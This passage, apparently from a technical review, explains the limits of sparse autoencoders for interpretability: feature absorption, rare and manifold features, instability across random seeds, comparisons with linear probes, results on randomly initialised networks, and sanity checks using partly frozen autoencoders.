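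Absorption is harder to notice. It happens when a specific feature never occurs without a general one, as "short" never occurs without "starts with S". Suppose the base model stores "starts with S" along (1, 0) and "short" along (0, 1), so that the word "sand" has the hidden state (1, 0) and "short" has (1, 1). Two different SAEs can each reconstruct both hidden states exactly.

| | "sand": general latent | "sand": specific latent | "short": general latent | "short": specific latent | Penalty for "short" |
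|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

In the second SAE, the "short" latent writes back the S direction as well as its own, and the encoder computes h₁ − h₂ for the general latent, so the general latent does not fire on "short". The reconstruction is just as good and the sparsity penalty is lower, so training moves towards this solution. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees one of its k active latents to represent something else.

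Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four features in a 50-dimensional toy setting. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When they changed one feature so that it fired only if a second, more general feature also fired, the latent for the general feature did not fire wherever the specific one did.

The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. An SAE on its third layer has a latent that seems to detect tokens starting with S. It fires on most of them but not on "short", although a linear probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. A latent for the word "short" fires instead. Its direction is about a fifth as aligned with the probe as the general latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's "starts with S" direction.

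Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the component along the probe's direction, switching off the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using information that the general latent did not show.

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably understates the problem, because it counts only cases where the general latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly replaces it.

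Something similar could happen with deception. If an SAE had a specific latent for perjury, a general deception latent might not activate on courtroom lies, and a researcher who tested the general latent only on those lies would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat perjury as deception. The first-letter task is a convenient test because the right answers are known, but it doesn't show how often this happens to abstract concepts.

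Peng and colleagues are more hopeful about wider SAEs. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. At 512 latents, one latent for text beginning with "a" fired on at least 88% of the examples for each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". At 2,048 latents, "ab", "ap" and "as" had their own latents, and the general latent fired on only 24%, 34% and 39% of their examples, though it still fired on every "ah" example. In still wider SAEs, the general latent's coverage recovered.

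The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents per text as the largest ones. Too tight a limit on active latents may therefore explain much of the loss. The question remains open for language models, because Peng and colleagues studied whole-text embeddings, and Chanin and colleagues, who did study language models, compared only two widths, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

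### Rare features and curved ones

An SAE with too few latents has to leave some features out, and the loss function determines which. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of allocation. Suppose feature i occurs in a share pᵢ of hidden states, always at strength 1. Without a latent, it costs 1 unit of reconstruction error each time it occurs. With a latent, it costs only the sparsity penalty λ. A latent for feature i therefore saves

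pᵢ(1 − λ)

on average, and an SAE with N latents does best by covering the N most common features. Templeton and colleagues observed roughly this order in Claude 3 Sonnet. An abstraction that the base model represents perfectly well can go without a latent simply because it seldom comes up.

Peng and colleagues prove a similar result under weaker assumptions about the SAE. A feature is guaranteed a latent if its frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all features beyond the m-th most common, where m is the dictionary width. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of features guaranteed a latent is proportional to the square root of m. With a million latents, that is a thousand features times an unknown constant. The SAEs in their simulations recovered a much larger share of features than the theorem guarantees.

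More latents may not help if common features use them up. Some features are curved sets of points, or manifolds, such as the circle in which some language models represent the days of the week. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as the SAE divided the circle into shorter arcs, with one latent for each. A circle could take dozens of latents before the loss stopped improving.

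Whether this crowds out other features depends on two rates. Let the frequency of the i-th most common feature fall as i^−(1+α), and let the error on a manifold fall as n^−β when n latents cover it. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, that number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and most new latents go to manifolds the SAE has already covered. In one simulation with a single common manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

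Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs are in this regime. When points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, which may be more realistic, the improvement levelled off early and the SAE did not keep dividing the manifold.

### What each architecture assumes

As the exclusive-or example showed, a single ReLU latent can track only a linearly readable property. According to *Projecting Assumptions*, the same limit applies to JumpReLU, a variant with a learned threshold for each latent. Such latents can miss concepts that depend on both the length and the direction of the hidden state.

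TopK latents, which compete to stay active, can separate concepts that differ in angle. But TopK allows the same number of active latents for every hidden state, so that number can't suit both a concept that needs one direction and a concept that needs several.

*Projecting Assumptions* tested these predictions on synthetic data and on activations from real models. The standard SAEs missed concepts that violated their assumptions, and a new design built to handle both problems recovered concepts the standard ones had missed. A researcher who finds no latent for a concept with one architecture may therefore find one with another architecture on the same hidden states.

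### The same model, a different random seed

SAEs can learn different latents even when they share an architecture. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents were shared.

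SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, shared 42% of their latents. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. The overlap fell with wider dictionaries and with more active latents, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK ones.

Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.87. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages. Someone who searched only the second SAE might have concluded that Pythia had no feature for these country names.

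Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give some reason to think that abstractions are less affected by this than other features are. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared under another seed. The average rate was about 75%, but most latents reappeared either almost always or almost never.

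Stable latents more often had explanations about phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings. Unstable latents more often responded to spelling, capitals or punctuation, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations, against 11% for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because the unstable ones fire less often. This still degraded the reconstruction much less than switching off the stable ones.

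Even the unstable latents, taken together, covered much the same region of the hidden-state space under every seed, though each SAE divided that region differently. The base model may well encode something there that no single latent captures reliably.

### How much text, and which text

An SAE can only learn from features that occur in its training text. A feature that appears once in 100 million tokens turns up about five times in 500 million. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction came close to the reference with far less data, but the latents needed much more data to stabilize. The figures below are for Gemma-2-2B and use the same strict matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that applies its limit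 to a whole batch of tokens.

| Training tokens | Latents matching the 500-million-token SAE, ReLU | The same, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

The last row is less bad than it looks, because even two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens could differ a good deal. Still, a low reconstruction error is clearly no sign that an SAE has found all the features it will find.

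There is less evidence on the choice of training text. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched across any two collections. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure was mostly 0% and never more than 15%. Features common in both collections were more likely to match, as the theory predicts, so a concept that is rare in one collection could easily be missing from the SAE trained on it.

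Ordinary web text may also be partly unfamiliar to the base model. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Cho and colleagues, who found that SAEs were more consistent across seeds when trained on text the base model had generated. None of these experiments runs the most direct test, which would be to remove from the SAE's training text an abstraction that the base model is known to encode.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

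Some of what an SAE misses ends up in its reconstruction error, the difference between the hidden state and the rebuilt version:

e = h − ĥ

When the TopK SAE in the small example rebuilt (3, 2) as (1.5, 2), the error was (1.5, 0), which lies along the direction of latent 1. The hidden state still contains that direction, but latent 1 is not among the active latents.

Michaud and colleagues mention two possible sources of such error in real models. The models may have an enormous number of very rare features, which wider SAEs should gradually pick up. Or the SAE's assumptions about structure may be wrong, in which case width alone won't help. Chanin and colleagues cite a finding by Engels and colleagues that not all of the error breaks down into linear features, which suggests that rare features can't account for all of it.

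Researchers who test the effect of a single latent often add the autoencoder's error back to its reconstruction, as Chanin and colleagues did, so that the model's output doesn't change for other reasons. But this means the model may be relying on information that no latent represents.

### Latents against linear probes

A linear probe avoids most of these problems. It takes the original hidden state as input, including whatever the SAE would leave in its reconstruction error. It doesn't have to reconstruct anything, and the property it is trained to detect doesn't compete with other features for a latent.

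In the first-letter experiments, no SAE matched the probe. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* made a similar comparison for answerability, using SAEs with 131,000 latents on an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model. The latents that did best on 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them, reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on other SQuAD questions, while the probes reached about 0.9. Some gap is expected, because a probe has thousands of weights fitted to the task, while a single latent has only a scale and an offset.

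Neither method was reliably better on other kinds of question. Both did well on equations that sometimes contained an undefined variable. A few of the latents did well on questions about the age of real and invented celebrities, while the probe did badly. The study also cites earlier work by Kantamneni and colleagues, which found that SAE latents beat ordinary probes in some settings, such as very small or corrupted datasets, but gave mixed results on text in other languages.

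These comparisons show how much weight a missing latent deserves. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(no latent | not encoded) / P(no latent | encoded)

A search for an abstraction that isn't encoded will almost always fail, so the top number of the ratio is close to 1. If SAEs missed only 5% of encoded abstractions, the ratio would be about 20, and a failed search would be strong evidence of absence. If they missed half, the ratio would be only 2. The true miss rate is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of what a language model encodes, but absorption, rarity and the choice of seed all raise it.

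A missing latent should therefore count as evidence that a property is absent only if a probe on the same hidden states also fails to find it. If the probe succeeds, the property is linearly readable even if the SAE has no latent for it, though it may lack a sparse direction of its own, like "animal" in the earlier example. Similarly, a short, dull list of latents from a weak base model is not enough to show that the model lacks rich abstractions.

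### When the probe fails too

A failed linear probe is evidence only against a linear encoding. No linear probe can detect the exclusive-or of two signs, and linear probes could also miss a concept that depends on the length of the hidden state. Chanin and colleagues cite a transformer trained on Othello games. Li and colleagues used nonlinear probes to read the board state from its activations, and Nanda later showed that it also represented the board linearly.

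A failure to find the abstraction may also come from the labels. When the answerability study trained its probes and selected its latents on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, results on the other datasets often became considerably worse. The unanswerable examples in BoolQ pair a question with a passage from a similar example, which is only one way for a question to be unanswerable.

The choice of layer also matters, and its effect is easy to confuse with that of the choice of labels. In the same study, results were generally worse at layer 20 than at layer 31, and at layer 20 both the SQuAD-trained probe and the latents selected on SQuAD did especially badly on the celebrity questions. But a later search using celebrity questions found good latents for them at layer 20, so that layer already encoded which celebrities were familiar to the model, in a form that a linear probe could have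 read.

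## What do sparse autoencoders find in a network that was never trained?

An SAE trained on a network with random weights finds many latents that are easy to label, and its average scores can come close to those for a trained network. But most of these latents seem to activate on single tokens. Comparisons of trained and random networks have so far found little evidence of abstract features in the random ones.

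Random weights contain nothing learned from text, so the comparison tests how much of what an SAE finds can come from the text, the network's architecture and the SAE itself.

### Five versions of the same model

Heap and colleagues ran this test on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model that differed in their weights and in their token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as input to the first layer.

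| Version | Weights in the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step-0 | The model's own starting weights | The model's own starting values |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Gaussian noise | Gaussian noise |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Gaussian noise | Trained |
| Control | Trained | Fresh noise every time a token occurs |

The Gaussian noise has the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix it replaces. This keeps the weights at their trained scale, which can differ a lot from their scale before training.

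In the control, a word such as "paper" enters the model as a different random vector each time it appears, so the hidden states contain no information about which words are in the text. By the data processing inequality, no SAE could recover that information. The control's scores therefore provide a baseline for hidden states that lack it.

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream with 100 million tokens of ordinary training text. Each SAE had 64 latents for every dimension of the hidden state, or 32,768 for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest, with 32 active per token. They trained SAEs on every layer of the smallest models and every fourth layer of the largest.

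They then picked 100 latents at random from each SAE and scored them with Paulo and colleagues' pipeline. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the labels and did the scoring, mainly by fuzzing. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the scorer ranks a correctly marked excerpt above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### The scores are similar

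The trained and random versions had similar auto-interpretability scores, and both were far from the control. The gap between trained and random was wider in small models than in large ones, but in many settings the average score was not enough to tell whether the base model had been trained.

Scores also rose with model size in every version except the control. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because larger models had wider SAEs, whose latents are more specific. The rise also occurred in untrained models, so in trained models it is not necessarily due to what larger models learn.

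Reconstruction was also similar for the trained and random models. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) reports explained variance, the share of the variation in the hidden states that the SAE reproduces, for the smallest Pythia model and a random version that kept the trained embeddings. The comparison used the same SAE design and the same amount of text for both.

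| SAEs on Pythia-70M | Trained model | Randomised model |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, range over layers | 0.70 to 0.82 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Explained variance, mean | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Cosine similarity of state and reconstruction | 0.92 to 0.99 | 1 |
| Sum of latent strengths | 24.0 to 50.8 | 27.4 to 38.3 |

In Heap and colleagues' experiments, the control was often much harder to reconstruct than the other versions, and its error tended to grow with depth while the error of the others shrank. The re-randomised models were closer to the trained model than the step-0 model was, especially on the sum of latent strengths in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect that the scale of the weights explains this. If so, some of what these metrics measure has little to do with what the model learned in training.

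The results held up when Heap and colleagues changed the SAEs. For Pythia-160M, they tried 16 to 128 latents per dimension, with 16 or 32 active at a time. For two other models, they trained the SAEs on ten times as much text. On Pythia-1B, they trained much cruder SAEs, with two latents per dimension and four active at a time. These reconstructed the hidden states clearly less accurately, but their auto-interpretability scores were about the same. So the score can be insensitive both to the quality of the SAE and to whether the base model was trained.

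### Why loss recovered means nothing here

Researchers often judge an SAE by a metric called loss recovered. They replace a model's hidden states with the SAE's reconstructions, let the model carry on from there, and check how much worse it predicts the next token. Let L be the model's normal loss, L_SAE its loss with the reconstructions, and L_zero its loss when zeros replace the hidden states. Then

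loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

A score of 1 means the reconstructions are as good as the originals for this purpose, and a score of 0 means they are no better than zeros. Bricken and colleagues' main SAE scored 0.79.

The metric works only if the hidden states help the model predict, which isn't true of a random model. A model that assigns equal probability to 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8, and deleting its hidden states can hardly raise that loss. The following losses are invented to illustrate this.

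| | Normal loss | With reconstructions | With zeros | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 3.00 | 3.50 | 11.00 | 0.94 |
| Random model | 10.85 | 10.86 | 10.87 | 0.50 |

Changing any of the losses by 0.01 would hardly affect the trained model's score, but the same change in the middle column would move the random model's score to 0 or 1. Heap and colleagues therefore say the metric makes sense only for the trained model.

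Lan and colleagues report a metric they call "cross entropy loss", which is apparently loss recovered. It is 0.78 to 0.94 for their SAEs on the trained model and 1 for those on the randomised one. Taken at face value, these results would mean that SAEs work better on a network that can't predict anything than on a trained one.

### Token entropy separates the versions

Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents differed in kind despite their similar scores, so they measured token entropy, which is low for a latent that fires on one token and higher for one that fires on many. Token entropy rose with depth in trained models, but in random models it was generally lower and did not rise. In the control it was high throughout, as expected when no token has a consistent vector that a latent could detect.

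Heap and colleagues also plotted the entropy of each latent against its auto-interpretability score for the largest Pythia model:

- In the control, latents had high entropy and low scores. They fired on many different tokens, and no label predicted where.
- In the random models, scores fell as entropy rose. Labels worked for latents that fired on one token or a few, and worked less well the more tokens a latent covered.
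- In the trained model, this relationship was weaker, and some latents had both high entropy and high scores. They fired on many different tokens, and a short label still predicted where.

Latents with high entropy and high scores are the best candidates for abstractions, but an average score can hide them. As an invented example, suppose half of a trained model's latents activate on single tokens and score 0.95, while the other half are more abstract and score 0.75. The average is 0.85. If 70% of a random model's latents activate on single tokens and score 0.95, while the rest have no clear pattern and score 0.62, the average is also about 0.85. Abstract latents tend to be harder to label than single-token ones, so having more of them does little to raise a model's average score and may even lower it.

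Heap and colleagues also published a small random sample of latents from the largest model. For the random versions, the sample includes latents for "papers", "trainers", "small" and "tasks". One latent in layer 28 of a re-randomised model fires on the token "lat", which appears in the web address of the *Los Angeles Times*, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov. The three have only those letters in common, so even at that depth the latent was still responding to the input token.

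Not all the latents sampled from the trained network are abstractions. One in layer 8 fires on words like "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development, which is at least somewhat more abstract than a single token. But another, in layer 12, fires on an unusual symbol, parts of "in JDK6" and pieces of a file path, and its label is a long list of punctuation and grammar.

Some very simple latents also got poor labels. One latent in a random model fires on "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark, but the Llama model labeled it as firing on nouns for people or entities with authority over something. The scores therefore depend on the model that writes the labels as well as on the latents.

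### Sparse structure that was already in the text

Heap and colleagues consider two explanations for why a random network gives readable latents. One is that the input is already sparse and random layers preserve this sparsity. The other is that random layers make their input sparser, or even create sparse structure where there was none.

Text is sparse in the sense that each position holds exactly one token out of about 50,000. Every occurrence of "papers" enters the network as the same vector, and because the residual stream is a running sum, part of that vector can remain at the final layer. This holds whether the vector was learned or drawn at random, as long as it is the same every time. That would explain why random embeddings gave results much like trained ones, while drawing a new random vector for each occurrence did not.

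Heap and colleagues give a short argument that multiplication by a matrix preserves superposition. Suppose the input x is a sum of sparse features plus some noise:

x = D z + noise

The columns of D are the feature directions, and z lists the feature strengths, most of them near zero. If a layer multiplies x by a matrix W, then

W x = (W D) z + W × noise

The output is still a sum of the same sparse features, with the same list of strengths z. The features now have different directions, the columns of W D, and the noise has a different shape.

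The small SAE example had three feature directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A matrix with rows (1, −2) and (0.5, 1), chosen without regard to the features, turns them into (1, 0.5), (−2, 1) and (−1, 1.1). The hidden state (3, 4), which was 5 units of the third feature, becomes (−5, 5.5), which is 5 units of that feature's new direction. An SAE trained on the outputs would have to learn the new directions, but it could still rebuild the transformed state with one active latent.

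The argument covers only the linear part of a layer. To see what a nonlinear layer does, Heap and colleagues generated 10,000 points from three sparse features packed into two dimensions, then passed them through a small random network with a ReLU. When plotted, the inputs form arms along the feature directions. The outputs also form arms, with fewer points between them, so the random network seems to have made the structure clearer in this case.

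### Why the surviving features are mostly single tokens

Preserving the sparse structure of the input mostly means preserving tokens, because tokens are what the input consists of. The reconstruction loss gives an SAE little reason to go further. As the cat, dog and horse example showed, a shared latent pays off only if the words' hidden states have a direction in common. For n equally common words with vectors of length 1 and a cosine similarity of c between any two, the shared latent removes this share of the squared error:

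(1 + (n − 1)c) / n

Random embeddings in a large space are nearly at right angles, so their cosine similarity c is close to 0, and a latent shared by n words removes only about 1/n of the error for each word. With 20 related words, that is 5%, whereas a latent for a single word would remove all of that word's error. If the base model has learned that the words are related, and c is 0.5, the shared latent removes 52.5% of the error for each of the 20 words.

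Random weights contain no information about which words are related, so nothing makes a layer with random weights move "forgery" towards "perjury" rather than towards an unrelated word. The dictionaries here were also large. The widest had about five latents for every token in Pythia's vocabulary, which put little pressure on the SAE to use one latent for several words.

One of the random versions kept the trained embeddings. Related words often have similar vectors in trained embeddings, and random layers could pass some of this similarity on, so an SAE might find a few broader features in this version, which would still come from training. But token entropy was low here too, and the published sample consists of the latents for "lat", "small" and "tasks".

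### Sparse structure that random layers create

Heap and colleagues tested the other explanation with artificial data whose true features they knew. They placed 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active in each data point, and trained ReLU SAEs on this data. With a suitable sparsity penalty and enough latents, the SAEs recovered the true feature directions almost perfectly.

They then passed the data through a two-layer network with random weights and trained new SAEs on the outputs. The true directions no longer apply after a nonlinear network, so they used an indirect measure, namely how sparse an SAE's latents can be while still explaining a given share of the variance. For comparison, they did the same with Gaussian noise matching the data's mean and standard deviation.

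Before the data passed through the random network, SAEs reached a given accuracy with much sparser latents on the data with real features than on the noise. Afterward, the difference was much smaller. The outputs were fairly sparse whether or not the inputs contained features, which suggests that random layers can create sparse structure out of noise. The ReLU is probably part of the reason, because it sets about half of the units in the middle layer to zero for any given input.

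Heap and colleagues also tested GloVe, an older set of word vectors learned from which words occur near each other. These vectors were easier to represent sparsely than matching noise, but by a smaller margin than the artificial data had been. Passing either the word vectors or the noise through a random network again made it easier to represent sparsely.

The readable latents in random models could come from structure in the text or from sparsity that the network creates. Researchers found some support for both explanations and left open which matters more in real transformers. Their noise control suggests that sparsity created by a network isn't enough to make latents readable. A network given noise can still produce sparse patterns, but these have no consistent relation to the words, so no label can predict them. The test isn't clean, because the control uses trained weights and the toy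 experiments use random ones. Still, the readable latents in random models probably come more from the text than from any structure that the layers create.

### An earlier comparison by eye

SAE researchers had used random networks before. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model, which kept the weight values but lost their learned arrangement. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled network's feedforward activations and read through the latents.

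Many of the features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as computer code or LaTeX, a markup language for scientific documents. Bricken and colleagues couldn't make much sense of these and invited readers to check for themselves. They concluded that training creates richer structure in the activations than the distribution of tokens alone would produce.

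Bricken and colleagues' results agree quite well with the later study by Heap and colleagues, although they seem to contradict it. Both studies found many single-token latents in random networks, and latents covering several tokens were harder to explain there. Bricken and colleagues interpreted the latents themselves, which is open to bias because they knew which network was random. Heap and colleagues used an automated average, which is harder to bias but doesn't distinguish a label for "papers" from a label for economic development.

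Bricken and colleagues also described a test whose result the text alone couldn't explain. An SAE is trained without any information about what the later parts of the model do with a latent's direction. If strengthening a latent that fires on Arabic text makes the model produce Arabic text, that effect must come from the model. They had a language model label a latent based only on where it fires, then use the label to predict which tokens the latent makes more likely to come next. The predictions were right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for single neurons and 50% for guessing. In a random network, a latent for "papers" would promote suitable next words only by chance.

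### Random weights in board-game models

Some of the clearest evidence comes from language models trained on written records of chess and Othello games. Karvonen and colleagues, whose work Heap and colleagues discuss, trained SAEs on such models. The moves so far determine which piece is on which square, so the researchers could check latents against the real board instead of judging whether a label sounded right. SAEs on models with random weights did far worse than SAEs on trained ones.

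The contrast with the Pythia results makes sense because a latent for the word "papers" gets the maximum score on ordinary text, whereas one that follows the latest move in a chess record reveals little about the rest of the board, which depends on many earlier moves. A random network's hidden states almost certainly contain those moves in some form, since the injectivity theorem also applies to random weights. So the board is encoded in the sense that the information is present, but the SAE could not extract it in a usable form. This is close to what the broad form of the claim predicts for a base model that has learned nothing.

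The result supports the view that SAEs need a trained model to find properties that depend on a long context. But both games have simple, exact rules, and the state of a chessboard is a very different property from deception. The result therefore doesn't show how much training a language model needs before an SAE can find the kind of abstraction people look for in text.

### Comparing the arrangement of latents

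Lan and colleagues asked whether SAE latents are arranged the same way for a random network as for the trained one. If they are, two trained models could have similar arrangements simply because both processed the same text.

They ran both versions of Pythia-70M on the same 40,000 tokens and paired each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activity was most correlated with it. They dropped pairs that fired mainly on spaces and punctuation, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs in which several latents shared a partner. They then compared the directions of the remaining latents using SVCCA and representational similarity analysis. SVCCA finds linear transformations that best align the two sets of directions and averages the resulting correlations. Representational similarity analysis measures the distances between latents within each SAE and tests whether latents close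 together in one have partners that are close together in the other.

Both measures gave very low values for the trained Pythia model and its randomised copy, even between matching layers. By contrast, a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, two trained models of different sizes, had an SVCCA score of 0.70. Lan and colleagues take this as a sign that their method detects structure the models have computed, beyond the sparsity of the text.

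Two limitations weaken this evidence. Only about 1% of the pairs survived the filters, so the scores describe a small part of each dictionary. The SAEs were also weak, because Lan and colleagues trained them on only 100 million tokens, compared with 8.2 billion for the public SAEs on the same model. When they trained two such SAEs on the trained Pythia-70M with different random seeds, the average SVCCA score between matching layers was only 0.376. Some of the low similarity between trained and random models must therefore come from the SAEs themselves.

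Even so, the reconstruction figures for these SAEs hardly differed. Two SAEs can look equally good on standard metrics and still have latents that relate to one another quite differently.

### How far the claim goes

In the first version of their study, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, Heap and colleagues suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In the later version, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, they instead fault the metrics, as the new title indicates. They say explicitly that SAEs may well capture more from trained transformers than from random ones, and claim only that a high average auto-interpretability score is not enough to show this.

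That narrower claim is well supported, at least for the models tested. Heap and colleagues tested one family of models on one collection of text and used one model to write the labels. They describe their analysis of token entropy as preliminary.

The first version also drew informal replies in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, where people compared the result to a brain-imaging study that had seemed to detect activity in a dead salmon. One commenter argued that the scores were similar because random networks still produce single-token latents, which are the easiest kind to label, and pointed out that the random examples in the paper's appendix were of this kind. The commenter also cited a latent that follows a token's position in the text and said, without reporting a test, that an SAE on a random transformer would not find one like it.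 In another reply, someone blamed the way researchers evaluate SAEs and confidently predicted that latents from random networks would look much worse on inspection.

The replies accept the measurements but dispute what they mean for SAEs, and they largely agree with Heap and colleagues' own findings on single-token latents. Learning can't account for all readable features, because the random models yielded more than a few. The text and the SAE can't account for all of them either, because token entropy rose with depth only in trained models, and the board-game SAEs did clearly worse on untrained models. The more abstract features seem to need a trained base model. Single-token features do not, which fits with studies of checkpoints that find some features present from the start of training.

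Experiments on random base models also don't test what the SAE itself contributes, because the SAE was fully trained in every version. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests this by freezing some of the SAE's parts at random values.

One commenter suggested replacing the SAE with a linear probe. If an SAE trained on a random network has no latent for an abstract property, a probe would help show whether the property isn't linearly readable from the network's activations or the SAE didn't learn a latent for it.

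## How much do the features owe to the autoencoder's own training?

Training an SAE clearly improves its reconstructions, but partly random SAEs score close to fully trained ones on standard tests of their latents. Some latents in the partly random SAEs also seem to follow abstract themes when the base model is trained. Together with the results from untrained models, this suggests that abstractness comes mainly from the base model, although the two findings come from different studies.

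### Three ways to freeze part of an SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ran the main experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Alongside ordinary SAEs, they trained three versions in which one part could learn little or nothing:

- *Frozen decoder.* Each latent writes back a random direction that never changes. The encoder, which decides when the latent fires, trains as usual.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* Each direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
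- *Frozen encoder.* The encoder's weights stay random. Training sets only the threshold at which each latent fires and the direction it writes back.

The experiments used the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B at layers 12 and 19 and of Llama-3-8B at layer 16. The SAEs had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama, and were trained on 500 million tokens of web text. The main designs were BatchTopK, JumpReLU and ReLU, with a smaller test of TopK.

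The researchers measured interpretability with a form of detection scoring on 200 latents drawn at random from each variant, excluding those that almost never fired. GPT-4o-mini labelled each latent based on up to 15 passages, then judged whether each of 100 other passages activated it. Half of them did. The score is the share of these judgments that were correct.

Two further tests measured how useful the latents are. Sparse probing picks the one or five latents that best distinguish texts with some property, such as a profession or a programming language, and trains a small classifier on them. Causal editing uses a trained mask to select some of the latents for "Paris" and replaces their values with those for "Tokyo", then checks whether the model's output now puts Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

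### How close the scores are

Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. For reconstruction, the figures are 0.79 against 0.85. These numbers come from more than one baseline, so the table shows each baseline separately, for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with about 160 active latents per token.

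| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. The soft-frozen SAE does well on causal editing but scores 13 points below the trained SAE on probing with five latents. The frozen decoder does better on probing but leaves almost three times as much variance unexplained as the trained SAE. On interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE averages 0.88. The frozen encoder does much worse, with about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

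Across all models and layers, with three random seeds per SAE, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Three seeds are too few to detect small differences, so the comparisons with no significant difference are weak evidence of equality, and "match" is too strong a word. But the gaps are small enough to cast doubt on treating a high score as proof that an SAE has learned real features.

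Some of the causal editing scores are also uninformative. The score averages whether the targeted fact changes and whether other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing could get about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53. One of them, a JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder, explained none of the variance, and its latents were no better than guessing at sparse probing. It still scored 0.485 for causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version.

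### Known features that trained SAEs missed

Korznikov and colleagues also tested fully trained SAEs on artificial data with known features. Each artificial hidden state had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 features, and each feature had a random direction. The SAEs matched the data in size and sparsity, with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time.

When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE explained about two thirds of the variance, but its latents closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU SAEs did about as badly, as did Matryoshka SAEs, which nest a small dictionary inside a larger one.

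In a more realistic version, some features occurred in 6% of the hidden states and others in only 3 per million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. They mainly found the most common features.

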